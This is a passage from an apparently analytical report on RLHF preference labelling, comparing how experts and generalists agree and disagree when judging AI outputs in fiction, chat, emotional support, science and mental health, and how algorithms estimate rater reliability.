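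This requires the raters to make independent errors and most of them to be right more often than wrong. Suppose a pharmacist who is right 90 per cent of the time judges 100 drug pairs alongside two generalists who are each right 20 per cent of the time. The generalists agree on 68 pairs, and each agrees with the pharmacist on only 26. Accuracies of 90, 20 and 20 per cent would explain those figures, but so would 10, 80 and 80 per cent. Because the method starts from the majority vote, it chooses the second, incorrect set and treats the pharmacist's choice as evidence for the other answer. It labels about 7 pairs correctly, compared with 33 for a majority vote.

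Adding everyday pairs to the batch would help only partly. If the algorithm estimated one accuracy per rater, the pharmacist's good record on party invitations would raise that estimate, but each dissent on a drug pair would lower it. Routing needs a separate accuracy for each subject, and with separate estimates, everyday pairs no longer help show who is right about drugs.

### Learning skill and scores at the same time

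Newer methods estimate raters' reliability while learning the scores. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this for a fixed set of items that raters compare in pairs, and gives each rater a reliability β between −1 and 1. In each round, a rater's β is high if the items they chose have higher current scores than the ones they rejected. Votes from raters with a high β then count for more in the next set of scores. The estimates are relative, because doubling every score and halving every β leaves the predictions unchanged.

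The method doesn't need items with known answers. Shejole and colleagues present this as an advantage over Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that needs such items to set its starting values. On the drug pairs, though, known answers would be very useful, because the algorithm could use them to detect that the pharmacist is right.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to control tasks, giving each rater a trust value that can be negative. Two raters need not see the same pair, because the algorithm compares each vote with the scores of a shared reward model. However, reversing all the scores and trust values gives the same predictions. The reward model starts at zero and gives every rater equal weight, so the majority sets its initial direction. The method found the right direction about 99 per cent of the time in simulations where most raters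 were reliable, but on the drug pairs most raters are not reliable.

Choices between two options also provide particularly little information about a rater's skill. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that trains language models on labels from raters of varying skill and estimates one skill value per rater. The method ranked the raters correctly in every test. On four datasets with more than two options, it estimated the best rater's skill at 0.81 to 0.99, against a true value of 0.9. On PIQA, which has two options per question, its estimate for the best rater was 0.28.

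Large pools also produce too few votes per person. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average rater contributed only about 20 to 30 ratings, or roughly one for each of the 22 topics. Even if a rater answered 20 questions with known answers and got 80 per cent right, the estimate of their accuracy would be uncertain by about 18 points either way. With a pool like this, a developer could estimate skill for groups of raters but not for individuals, and grouping raters by degree or occupation amounts to subject routing again.

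All these methods also assume that raters want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they recognise it. If raters were choosing between a gold and a silver necklace, a rater who preferred the less popular one would get a low β.

### How far simulated raters resemble people

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared people's votes with labels from a program. The researchers trained a simulated figure to stand, walk and run, collecting labels in ten rounds. The program always chose the movement that scored higher under a hand-written reward. For the human labels, 50 people judged each pair of movements and the researchers used the most common choice. In the table, 1 means the figure did as well as one trained directly on the hand-written reward.

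| Task | Before last round: people | Before last round: program | After last round: people | After last round: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The two sources of labels gave similar results until the last round, after which the program's labels did better on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find the choice harder once the movements are close to the target. Yet agreement among the human raters rose during training, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, whereas the beta model predicts that agreement falls as the gap between two movements narrows. People may instead have shared an idea of good movement that differed from the hand-written reward. The figure trained to walk using human votes ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground. The researchers also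 measured success by the hand-written reward, which favours the program because it used the same reward to choose.

High agreement did not reliably indicate useful labels either. After one round of training, the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave worse results than 100 random pairs for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), but slightly better results for running (1.08 against 1.01).

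The program in this study made no errors, and the researchers did not choose among raters, so the results don't directly test the beta model or any routing method. But they suggest that simulated raters are more useful for developing algorithms than for predicting how much real raters would improve results. In 2022, Daniels-Koch and Freedman proposed a more direct test by using human experts on tasks that need special knowledge, or by training different people to judge different tasks. The later selection experiments by Freedman and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues did neither.

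## Do experts agree more than generalists, and do they choose differently?

Choosing raters carefully, whether by credential or by algorithm, helps only if experts judge differently from generalists. The cleanest test is to give both groups the same pairs of answers, so that any difference in their votes comes from the raters and not the questions. The best-known agreement rates in RLHF instead describe a single pool of raters, or compare hired raters with the researchers who wrote their instructions.

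### What the early projects found

Those rates date from 2019 to 2022, when models were far weaker, and are now mainly of historical interest. But they show how well researchers, the closest the early projects had to experts, agreed with each other.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that researchers and hired raters picked the same text as the best of several 44 per cent of the time on a sentiment task and 38 per cent of the time on summaries. These rates are not comparable with those for choices between two texts, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the result as an early sign that raters were not labelling what the researchers had in mind.

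OpenAI supervised its raters more closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. Raters then agreed with researchers on 77 per cent (±2 points) of two-way comparisons, excluding those where either side was indifferent. The researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent (±4 points).

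There is no evidence here that the researchers who designed the task agreed with each other more than the raters they hired did. The formula that converts agreement into accuracy gives 84 per cent for the researchers and 90 per cent for the hired raters. These estimates should not be taken literally, because the difference between the two agreement rates is within the margin of error and the researchers had coached the raters to judge as they did.

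The difficulty of the comparison mattered much more. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65 per cent, when one model had written both summaries, to about 80 per cent, when one was by a weaker model and the other by a person. It reached about 95 per cent on comparisons they had discussed, but those judgments were not independent. Extra votes also helped. On comparisons with enough votes, the most common choice of three raters matched the researchers 77 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a single rater.

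For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened applicants partly on how often they agreed with researchers. Those who passed agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test, and they agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time. The two groups may have judged different comparisons, but screening did not produce an obviously more consistent group.

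Anthropic chose many of its crowdworkers for the quality of their writing, expecting good writers to be good judges. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports only 63 per cent agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, probably because careless errors cancel out over tens of thousands of votes. This suggests that part of the disagreement was noise rather than a difference in standards.

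Errors that raters share don't cancel out in this way. In one of Anthropic's test pairs, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer is an admission of not knowing, and the other is a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher. The crowdworkers may not have been entirely to blame, since a researcher wrote the false answer and the reward model had been trained only on text written by other models.

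### Fiction: trained writers and general readers

The most detailed comparison of experts and general readers on the same items comes from fiction and literary non-fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes, nearly all studying for or holding a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. AI models wrote passages to the same brief, and readers compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which.

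The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. Three writers and about twenty general readers judged each pair. For quality, they chose the better-written passage. For style, they also saw a passage by the original author and chose the closer imitation.

In the study's first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, like the human writers, received a prompt with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. This produced 150 pairs for 50 authors. In the second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, which produced 90 pairs.

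| AI text and question | Experts choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Expert kappa | General reader kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The kappas are Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated the percentages for fine-tuned text, and those for prompted text follow from the odds ratios they report. An odds ratio below 1 means that raters favoured the human passage. For the quality of prompted text, the odds ratio was 0.13 for experts (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28) and 1.82 for general readers (1.53 to 2.15).

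These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human passage. In a two-way choice, the second figure is the reciprocal of the first, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 0.13 means odds of 0.36, so experts clearly preferred human writing but still chose the AI passage about 27 per cent of the time.

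The experts also agreed with each other more often. On the quality of prompted text, the kappas imply that two experts made the same choice about 77 per cent of the time, and two general readers about 55 per cent. The general readers weren't choosing at random, since as a group they leaned towards AI text, but one reader's choice on a given pair was almost no help in predicting another's. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, the combined verdict of about eight general readers would be as repeatable as a single expert's. Adding general readers would not make the verdict more like the expert's, though, because the two groups leaned in opposite directions.

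### What changed after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning brought the two groups' preferences closer together. On quality, both groups now favoured the AI passages, and the gap between their shares of votes for AI text fell from about 31 percentage points to 12.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports an even smaller remaining gap. It apparently uses the same experts and passages, with 131 lay judges, so it is not independent evidence. For each pair, it compares the majority choice of three experts with that of five lay judges. Experts preferred the human passage for 82.7 per cent of the prompted pairs and lay judges for 44.0 per cent, a gap of 38.7 points. After fine-tuning, the gap was 6.7 points and no longer statistically significant. But that test had only 90 majority verdicts from each group, and the analysis of individual votes, with 516 general readers, still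 showed a clear difference on quality.

The two groups can also reach similar totals while choosing different passages. After fine-tuning, the expert majority favoured the AI text in 56 of the 90 pairs and the lay majority did so in 62. With those totals, the two majorities could have agreed on as few as 28 pairs or as many as 84. For the prompted text, the totals mean that they must have differed on at least 58 of the 150 pairs. A developer who trains a reward model needs a label for each pair, so agreement on individual pairs matters more than which kind of writing each group prefers overall.

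After fine-tuning, experts agreed more with one another about quality, with kappa rising from 0.41 to 0.67, even though their votes split more evenly between human and AI text. General readers still agreed little more than chance would predict. The difference in agreement between the two groups therefore grew while their overall preferences became more similar.

### Why the two groups of readers differed

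The readers' written explanations suggest that experts and lay judges applied different standards. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that lay judges tended to reward text that flowed well and was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79 for lay judges, and more often pointed to particular lines, the narrator's point of view or imagery. One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace is known for writing very long sentences.

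Experts also marked down text from prompted models when AI-detection software flagged it as machine-written, while general readers did not. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of the link between detection and experts' preferences. After the models were fine-tuned, the software flagged only 3 per cent of the AI passages, and the experts' penalty largely disappeared.

The study can't show whether general readers failed to notice the clichés or noticed them and didn't mind. If they failed to notice, expert labels would give a developer information that general readers' labels could not. If they didn't mind, the two groups had different preferences, and training on expert labels would teach a model to write to the preferences of people with MFAs.

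Other features of the study may have contributed to the gap. The experts had written the human passages, so they may have favoured writing by people with similar training. They also earned $7.50 for each quality comparison, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, which may have affected how much care each group took. And experts didn't always apply the standards they valued. After learning which passages were AI-generated, one writer admitted looking mainly for readability and worried that they had chosen the easier text over the more distinctive one.

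### General chat: users and fact-checkers

Experts and generalists differ much less in everyday conversations with chatbots. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a public website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. To check the votes, the team asked two "experts", both graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, to judge a random sample of comparisons again. The experts checked the answers against outside sources and took three to five minutes over each pair.

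Each pair consisted of GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B (a much weaker model) or GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the table, the figures in brackets are the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge chose GPT-4-Turbo.

| Judges | Llama-2-13B as opponent | GPT-3.5-Turbo as opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Users and expert 1 | 72.8% (75%) | 73.8% (67%) |
| Users and expert 2 | 77.8% (73%) | 83.1% (71%) |
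| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% (79%) | 79.4% (76%) |

On average, users agreed with experts 77 per cent of the time, and the two experts agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. Nearly all of that gap comes from the comparisons with Llama-2-13B. In the comparisons with GPT-3.5-Turbo, users agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did. Each rate has a margin of error of at least six points, so the pattern is uncertain.

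The bracketed figures make the agreement between users and experts less impressive. Both groups preferred GPT-4-Turbo most of the time, and that alone would produce agreement of about 67 to 75 per cent. Users and the first expert agreed slightly less often than this on the Llama-2-13B pairs. They plainly recognised the same stronger model, but there is no sign that they agreed about which comparisons it lost. (The calculation is approximate, because the agreement rates may treat ties differently from the win rates.)

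The experts also preferred GPT-4-Turbo more often than users did. Users chose it over Llama-2-13B 81 per cent of the time, compared with 87 and 89 per cent for the experts. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, users chose it 76 per cent of the time and the experts 83 and 89 per cent. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in agreement to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and most disagreement between the experts to questions without a single right answer. The first explanation fits the win rates, since raters who catch more errors should favour the stronger model more often.

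But these experts had no special training in the subjects of the questions. Their advantages were time and a search engine, which a developer could also give to generalists. The users had written the questions, so they had the advantage of knowing what they wanted.

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar check on 100 comparisons from conversations about images. Excluding ties, users agreed with PhD students 72 per cent of the time, and the PhD students agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time. Including ties, the rates were 56 and 59 per cent. If errors were independent, the rates without ties would imply accuracy of about 80 per cent for users and 87 per cent for the PhD students. But with only 100 comparisons, the five-point gap in agreement could easily be chance. The gap is also about the same size as the improvement *Safe RLHF* reports from asking the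 same kind of crowdworker about helpfulness and safety separately.

Users and PhD students ranked the models in much the same order. Chou and colleagues calculated a score for each model from the users' votes and another from 516 judgments by the PhD students, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88. This supports using public votes to rank models, but it is weaker support for using them as training labels, because a ranking averages over many comparisons and can be right even when many individual votes are wrong.

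### Emotional support: noticing when a model takes sides

A warm reply to someone in distress can still do harm by confirming a mistaken view of events. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary readers notice this. They had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist.

The researchers looked for three behaviours in replies. Suppose someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner out of spite. A reply can soothe the writer by acknowledging the hurt, reframe the event by suggesting another reason for the cancellation, or endorse the writer's view by agreeing that the friend was spiteful. A reply can do more than one of these.

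Two people with clinical training and 94 lay raters recorded which behaviours were present in replies from the same set and how strong those behaviours were. Both groups rated 60 of the replies, each of which received about three lay ratings.

| Behaviour | Agreement between experts (weighted kappa) | Agreement between lay raters (ICC) | Expert-confirmed cases that lay raters found |
|---|---|---|---|
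| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |

The gap in agreement is only approximate, because kappas and ICCs are different statistics and the lay raters used a simplified form. Both groups found endorsement the hardest behaviour to judge. The last column compares the lay majority with the experts, counting a behaviour as present only if both experts marked it. For endorsement, the lay majority found 18 of the 30 cases that both experts marked, so the true rate could be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent. When both experts marked endorsement as absent, the lay majority agreed 86 per cent of the time. The lay majority was therefore more likely to miss endorsement when it was present than to mark it when it was absent.

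Missing it seems to have had very little effect on their overall ratings. Replies in the style of a friend contained more endorsement and less reframing than those in the style of a therapist, but lay raters found them about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. In a preference comparison, a generalist would see many such pairs as near ties, although a clinician might see an important difference.

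A clinician might not choose the therapist's reply, though. The experts recorded behaviours but did not say which reply was better, and Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement can be appropriate when someone really was treated unfairly. The expert standard for endorsement is also uncertain, because there were only two experts, with a kappa of 0.40 between them. The study is stronger evidence that the groups notice different things than that they would choose different replies.

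Two AI judges agreed with the experts more closely than the lay raters did. Their weighted kappas with the experts' average scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for the average lay scores. So a detailed description of the behaviour may let a model detect some of what generalists miss, at least when experts are available to check it.

### Science: researchers without a lay comparison

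*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected expert judgments on a much larger scale but had no lay group. In the first phase, 102 researchers asked questions about the scientific literature and compared two models' answers, which included citations. Each researcher had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training.

To measure agreement, a second researcher with a similar background judged 100 comparisons in each of four fields. To measure self-consistency, researchers judged comparisons again at least two weeks after their first vote.

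| Field | Agreement between researchers | Weighted kappa | Self-consistency | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 82% | 0.76 | 94% | 0.91 |
| Healthcare | 87% | 0.82 | 91% | 0.89 |
| Humanities and social science | 78% | 0.70 | 96% | 0.94 |
| Engineering | 82% | 0.75 | 93% | 0.91 |
| Average | 82% | 0.76 | 94% | 0.91 |

Researchers contradicted their own earlier votes 6 per cent of the time and disagreed with each other 18 per cent of the time. If two researchers held the same settled views and differed only through carelessness, they would also disagree about 6 per cent of the time, so about two-thirds of the disagreement between researchers seems to reflect stable differences of opinion. That share would be smaller if some researchers remembered their first vote and repeated it.

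Researchers in humanities and social science were the most consistent with themselves and agreed the least with each other, as we would expect if they had firm but different standards. With only 100 comparisons in each field, the pattern could also be due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues offer indirect evidence that researchers choose differently from the public. They estimated how features of an answer affected its chance of winning, controlling for which model wrote it. Researchers favoured answers whose citations supported the claims (coefficient 0.155) and marked down answers whose citations were irrelevant or contradicted the claims (−0.154). On Search Arena, a public voting site for models that search the web, users rewarded supporting citations (0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27) almost equally. The Anthropic crowdworkers similarly liked web links that didn't work.

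Researchers were also less swayed by length. The coefficient for longer answers was 0.141 in SciArena, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena. Expertise may explain only some of this difference, because the sites also differ in their questions, models and layout, and SciArena removes bold text and bullet points from answers.

Three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 votes that other scientists had cast on the site. They left 17 unjudged because they didn't know the subject well enough. Of the other 133, they considered 74 per cent clearly reasonable, 17 per cent debatable and 9 per cent wrong.

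AI judges matched the researchers' votes less often than they match votes on general questions. The best judge tested, OpenAI's o3, chose the same answer as the researcher in 65.1 per cent of 2,000 comparisons, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Zhao and colleagues report that similar methods exceed 70 per cent on general chat. The models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Does higher agreement mean higher accuracy?

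Experts' higher agreement could come from shared tastes and blind spots as well as from knowledge. These studies can separate the two better in some domains than in others.

| Domain | Do experts agree more? | Do they choose differently? | Evidence of higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Yes, much more | Yes, but less so after fine-tuning | None, because there is no independent standard |
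| General chat | Somewhat | Slightly | Some, on matters of fact |
| Emotional support | Probably | They notice more endorsement, but their preferences are unknown | Weak, because two experts set the standard |
| Scientific literature | Unknown | Probably, on indirect evidence | Indirect, from their treatment of citations |

The evidence that experts were more accurate is strongest for general chat, where some of the errors they caught were factual. But those experts were not specialists in the subjects they judged, so this is weak evidence for hiring specialists. Fiction has the largest gap in agreement and the least evidence about accuracy, and choosing whose judgment to use there partly means choosing an audience. For emotional support, a stronger test would follow people over time to see whether replies that endorsed their view of events left them worse off.

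None of these studies had experts and generalists compare the same answers about code, law or medicine. HelpSteer3-Preference used only software engineers for its coding comparisons, and HealthBench used only physicians. Yang and colleagues' study of biomedical abstracts comes closer, but its crowd workers and medical experts marked words instead of choosing between answers, and the study treated the experts' highlights as correct.

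In these subjects, researchers could give experts and generalists the same pairs and score their choices by running the code, looking up the statute or consulting a drug reference. That would directly measure how much more often experts are right.

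## What does it mean when experts disagree with each other?

When one answer is correct, running the code or checking a drug reference settles the comparison. Often there is nothing to check, and two experts who understand an answer equally well can still judge it differently. A developer who sends each disputed pair to a single expert won't see when experts disagree.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

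Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, tested how much psychiatrists agree about chatbots' replies to people in distress. They wrote 90 user messages covering ten risks, such as the chatbot supporting suicidal thoughts, going along with a delusion or encouraging someone to keep drinking. For each risk, they varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message.

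Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them. A rubric described each score. For severity of potential harm, a 1 meant that death or irreversible harm was likely, and a 5 meant that no harm was foreseeable. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together, scoring practice examples and discussing where their scores differed.

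| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
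| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Jafari and colleagues treat an intraclass correlation (ICC) below 0.40 as poor reliability, and the ICC for a single psychiatrist's scores was below that on every factor. With all factors combined, only about 27 per cent of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies.

An ICC, like kappa, is also low when the items are very similar, and most of these replies were probably fairly safe. The psychiatrists' average scores for the two harm factors ranged from 3.9 to 4.8, which left little real variation between replies for them to agree on. The distance between their scores in points is therefore a useful check on the ICC. On average, each score was 0.60 points from the mean of the three for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where the psychiatrists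 agreed most. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, although the psychiatrists disagreed as much about replies on hallucinations as about those on suicide.

The gap in expert agreement between suicide and ADHD is small, though larger than chance would explain. For scale, scores of 4, 4 and 3 differ from their mean by an average of 0.44 points, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 by 0.67. Still, these results give no evidence that experts agree most closely where a mistake could be fatal.

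### Why the psychiatrists' scores differed

The widest gap was on boundaries and disclaimers, which covers how clearly a reply states the model's limits and says when to seek professional help. On a five-point scale, Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.82 and Psychiatrist C's averaged 2.13. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A scored as 4.

In interviews after the scoring, C said a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The psychiatrists also described different priorities. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat and not try again. C stressed that the same reply could suit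 one cultural community and be quite wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect coherent clinical outlooks, and that averaging them produces a number none of the psychiatrists would defend.

But the rubric may partly explain the disagreement on boundaries. A 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role, while a 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that never mentions being an AI, makes no diagnosis and recommends seeing a doctor fits neither description. C seems to have marked such replies down for the missing statement, while A seems to have given credit for the referral. Asking about the statement and the referral separately might have removed much of the gap.

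C's scores on the harm factors averaged more than 4.7. In the rubric Jafari and colleagues published, a 5 means no harm, so C would have found the replies the safest. Yet they interpret the high scores as a sign that C found the replies the most dangerous.

The alpha of −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues call worse than chance, could come from a steady difference in strictness between the psychiatrists, even if they didn't rank the replies in opposite orders. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, because their scores for the same reply would never match, while two scores drawn at random from their pooled scores would match half the time.

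A steady difference in strictness would matter less in preference comparisons, since a rater who scores every answer a point lower still picks the same winners. A rough calculation from the published figures gives an ICC of about 0.3 for boundaries after removing differences in strictness, which is better but still poor. C's standard would hardly show up in comparisons, because in about 85 per cent of random pairs C would have given both replies a 2 for boundaries and would have to choose on other grounds. The dataset would then contain a preference between two replies that C considered inadequate.

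Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent the whole profession, that the rubric was new, and that the psychiatrists saw single replies instead of whole conversations. The most serious limit is that each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how closely they would have matched their own scores a second time. Some were consistently stricter than others, but it is hard to tell whether their other disagreements reflect lasting differences in judgment or ordinary inconsistency.

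### When averaging works

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts scored 18 simulated Japanese-language sessions in which AI models played both counsellor and client. On four of the five scales, a single expert's intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.20 and 0.26, similar to a single psychiatrist's, while the panel average had an ICC between 0.79 and 0.84.

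Kiuchi and colleagues warn that the higher figures describe the data only roughly, because just eight to ten of the experts scored each session. The standard formula for averaged ratings gives 0.69 to 0.76 for a panel of nine, which is still fairly reliable. The same formula gives about 0.77 for nine psychiatrists, based on the pooled ICC of 0.269 for a single psychiatrist. The two studies look so different mainly because one panel was larger.

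This kind of reliability means that another panel recruited the same way would produce similar averages. Whether those averages mean anything depends on why the experts disagreed. Suppose a user mentions suicidal thoughts, and one reply immediately gives a crisis line while the other first asks questions to keep the user talking.

Suppose every clinician thinks the crisis-line reply is better by one point, but haste and fatigue add random errors with a standard deviation of two points. A single clinician will favour that reply 69 per cent of the time. Averaging nine clinicians' ratings raises this to 93 per cent, because it reduces the random errors and keeps the judgment they all share.

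Suppose instead that six of the nine favour the crisis-line reply by two points because they put safety first, and three favour the other reply by two points because they want the user to stay in contact. The average favours the crisis-line reply by 0.67 points, though none of the nine holds that view. Asking 900 clinicians split in the same proportions would only estimate that average more precisely. If the proportions were reversed, the other reply would win by 0.67 points, so the label depends on which clinicians the recruiter chooses.

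The counselling panel's averages do seem to carry some signal. Before the study, the researchers predicted that sessions would score higher if the AI counsellor had a structured procedure to follow. On four scales, these sessions scored 0.83 to 1.11 points higher than sessions where the same model had only minimal instructions.

The exception was "softening sustain talk", the skill of responding to a client's arguments against changing. One expert's ICC on this scale was 0.03, and the panel average reached only 0.30. Experts found the simulated clients compliant, so there were almost no responses to resistance to judge. Adding raters can't fix that, just as adding physicians can't supply the context missing from a HealthBench question.

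Developers can ask experts to judge some pairs twice to find out whether a disagreement comes from a slip or a difference of principle. An expert who slipped should often give a different answer the second time, while experts who differ on principle should still disagree, and should split the same way across many similar pairs.

### Standards that shift and are hard to describe

Experts' own standards may change over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry scored business proposals that AI systems had written from patents. About three months later, they scored some of the proposals again. Of these scores, 37.5 per cent stayed the same, 25 per cent fell by a point and 37.5 per cent rose by a point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores were compared, and the percentages could come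 from as few as eight.

Choices between two answers may be steadier than scores. The researchers in SciArena seldom reversed theirs, although the task and the interval were different.

Lin and colleagues also tried to make a language model imitate each expert's scoring. They adjusted the model using a few examples and a description of the expert's background, then added the expert's stated criteria. The criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. Experts may rely on knowledge they can't fully put into words. They also wrote the criteria after the scoring, so they may have been partly rationalising. The psychiatrists also gave their explanations afterwards, so their interviews have the same weakness.

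But the model was small (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) and may have made poor use of the extra text. It matched experts' scores 36 per cent of the time for technical validity but only 4 per cent for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that raters can judge technical validity largely from the proposal, while judging innovativeness takes outside knowledge and personal values. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the model did almost as well on market size as on technical validity, since market size also depends on outside knowledge.

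### What divides raters in everyday comparisons

Disagreement over values also occurs outside sensitive subjects. Zhang and colleagues counted a comparison as diverging if raters favoured different answers, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They found that 39 per cent of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24 per cent of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref comparisons and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 comparisons, at least one rater on each side thought their preferred answer was significantly better.

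The researchers sorted the causes into ten categories. The last column below lists who might be able to settle each kind of dispute; it is not part of their scheme.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% | The person who wrote it |
| Length | 38% | 44% | The user |
| Format | 20% | 32% | The user |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% | The user |
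| Technical level | 10% | 10% | The user |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% | The developer, by setting a policy |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% | Someone who knows the model |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | The developer, by setting a policy |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% | The developer, by setting a policy |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Someone who knows the subject |

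The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because a pair can have several causes of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as unclear prompts, length and technical level influence more than three-quarters of the disagreements.

An expert can settle a disagreement about an error but has no special authority over most other disagreements, and may even get them wrong. One MultiPref user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted to know what it meant. One answer explained that the thought experiment exposed a problem with the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other simply called its implications absurd. A physicist may well prefer the more exact answer, though it could be less useful to someone who has never studied physics.

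If a developer sent every diverging MultiPref comparison to an expert, the expert would read about seven pairs for each one with an error. Some of those errors would be obvious to anyone, since the error category includes garbled text. But the researchers who sorted the disagreements were not specialists in all the subjects, so they may have missed errors that only a specialist would see and attributed those disagreements to style.

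The ten-category taxonomy may also overstate how often raters want different things, because none of its categories covers careless raters. If four raters share the same preferences but each makes mistakes on 10 per cent of pairs, at least one will dissent on about a third of the pairs. A researcher who looks for a reason afterwards can nearly always find a difference in length or format to explain the disagreement. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides are better evidence of a real division, because a careless mistake is less likely to appear as a strong preference.

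### How a split vote becomes a confident score

When four raters split three to one, developers often keep only the majority vote, so the pair enters training as if all four had agreed. If they keep all four votes, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap between the two responses' scores reflects the split. But training rarely repeats a pair. The scores for a new pair depend on features, such as length, that won most often in earlier comparisons, so the gap can be wide even when people would disagree about the new pair.

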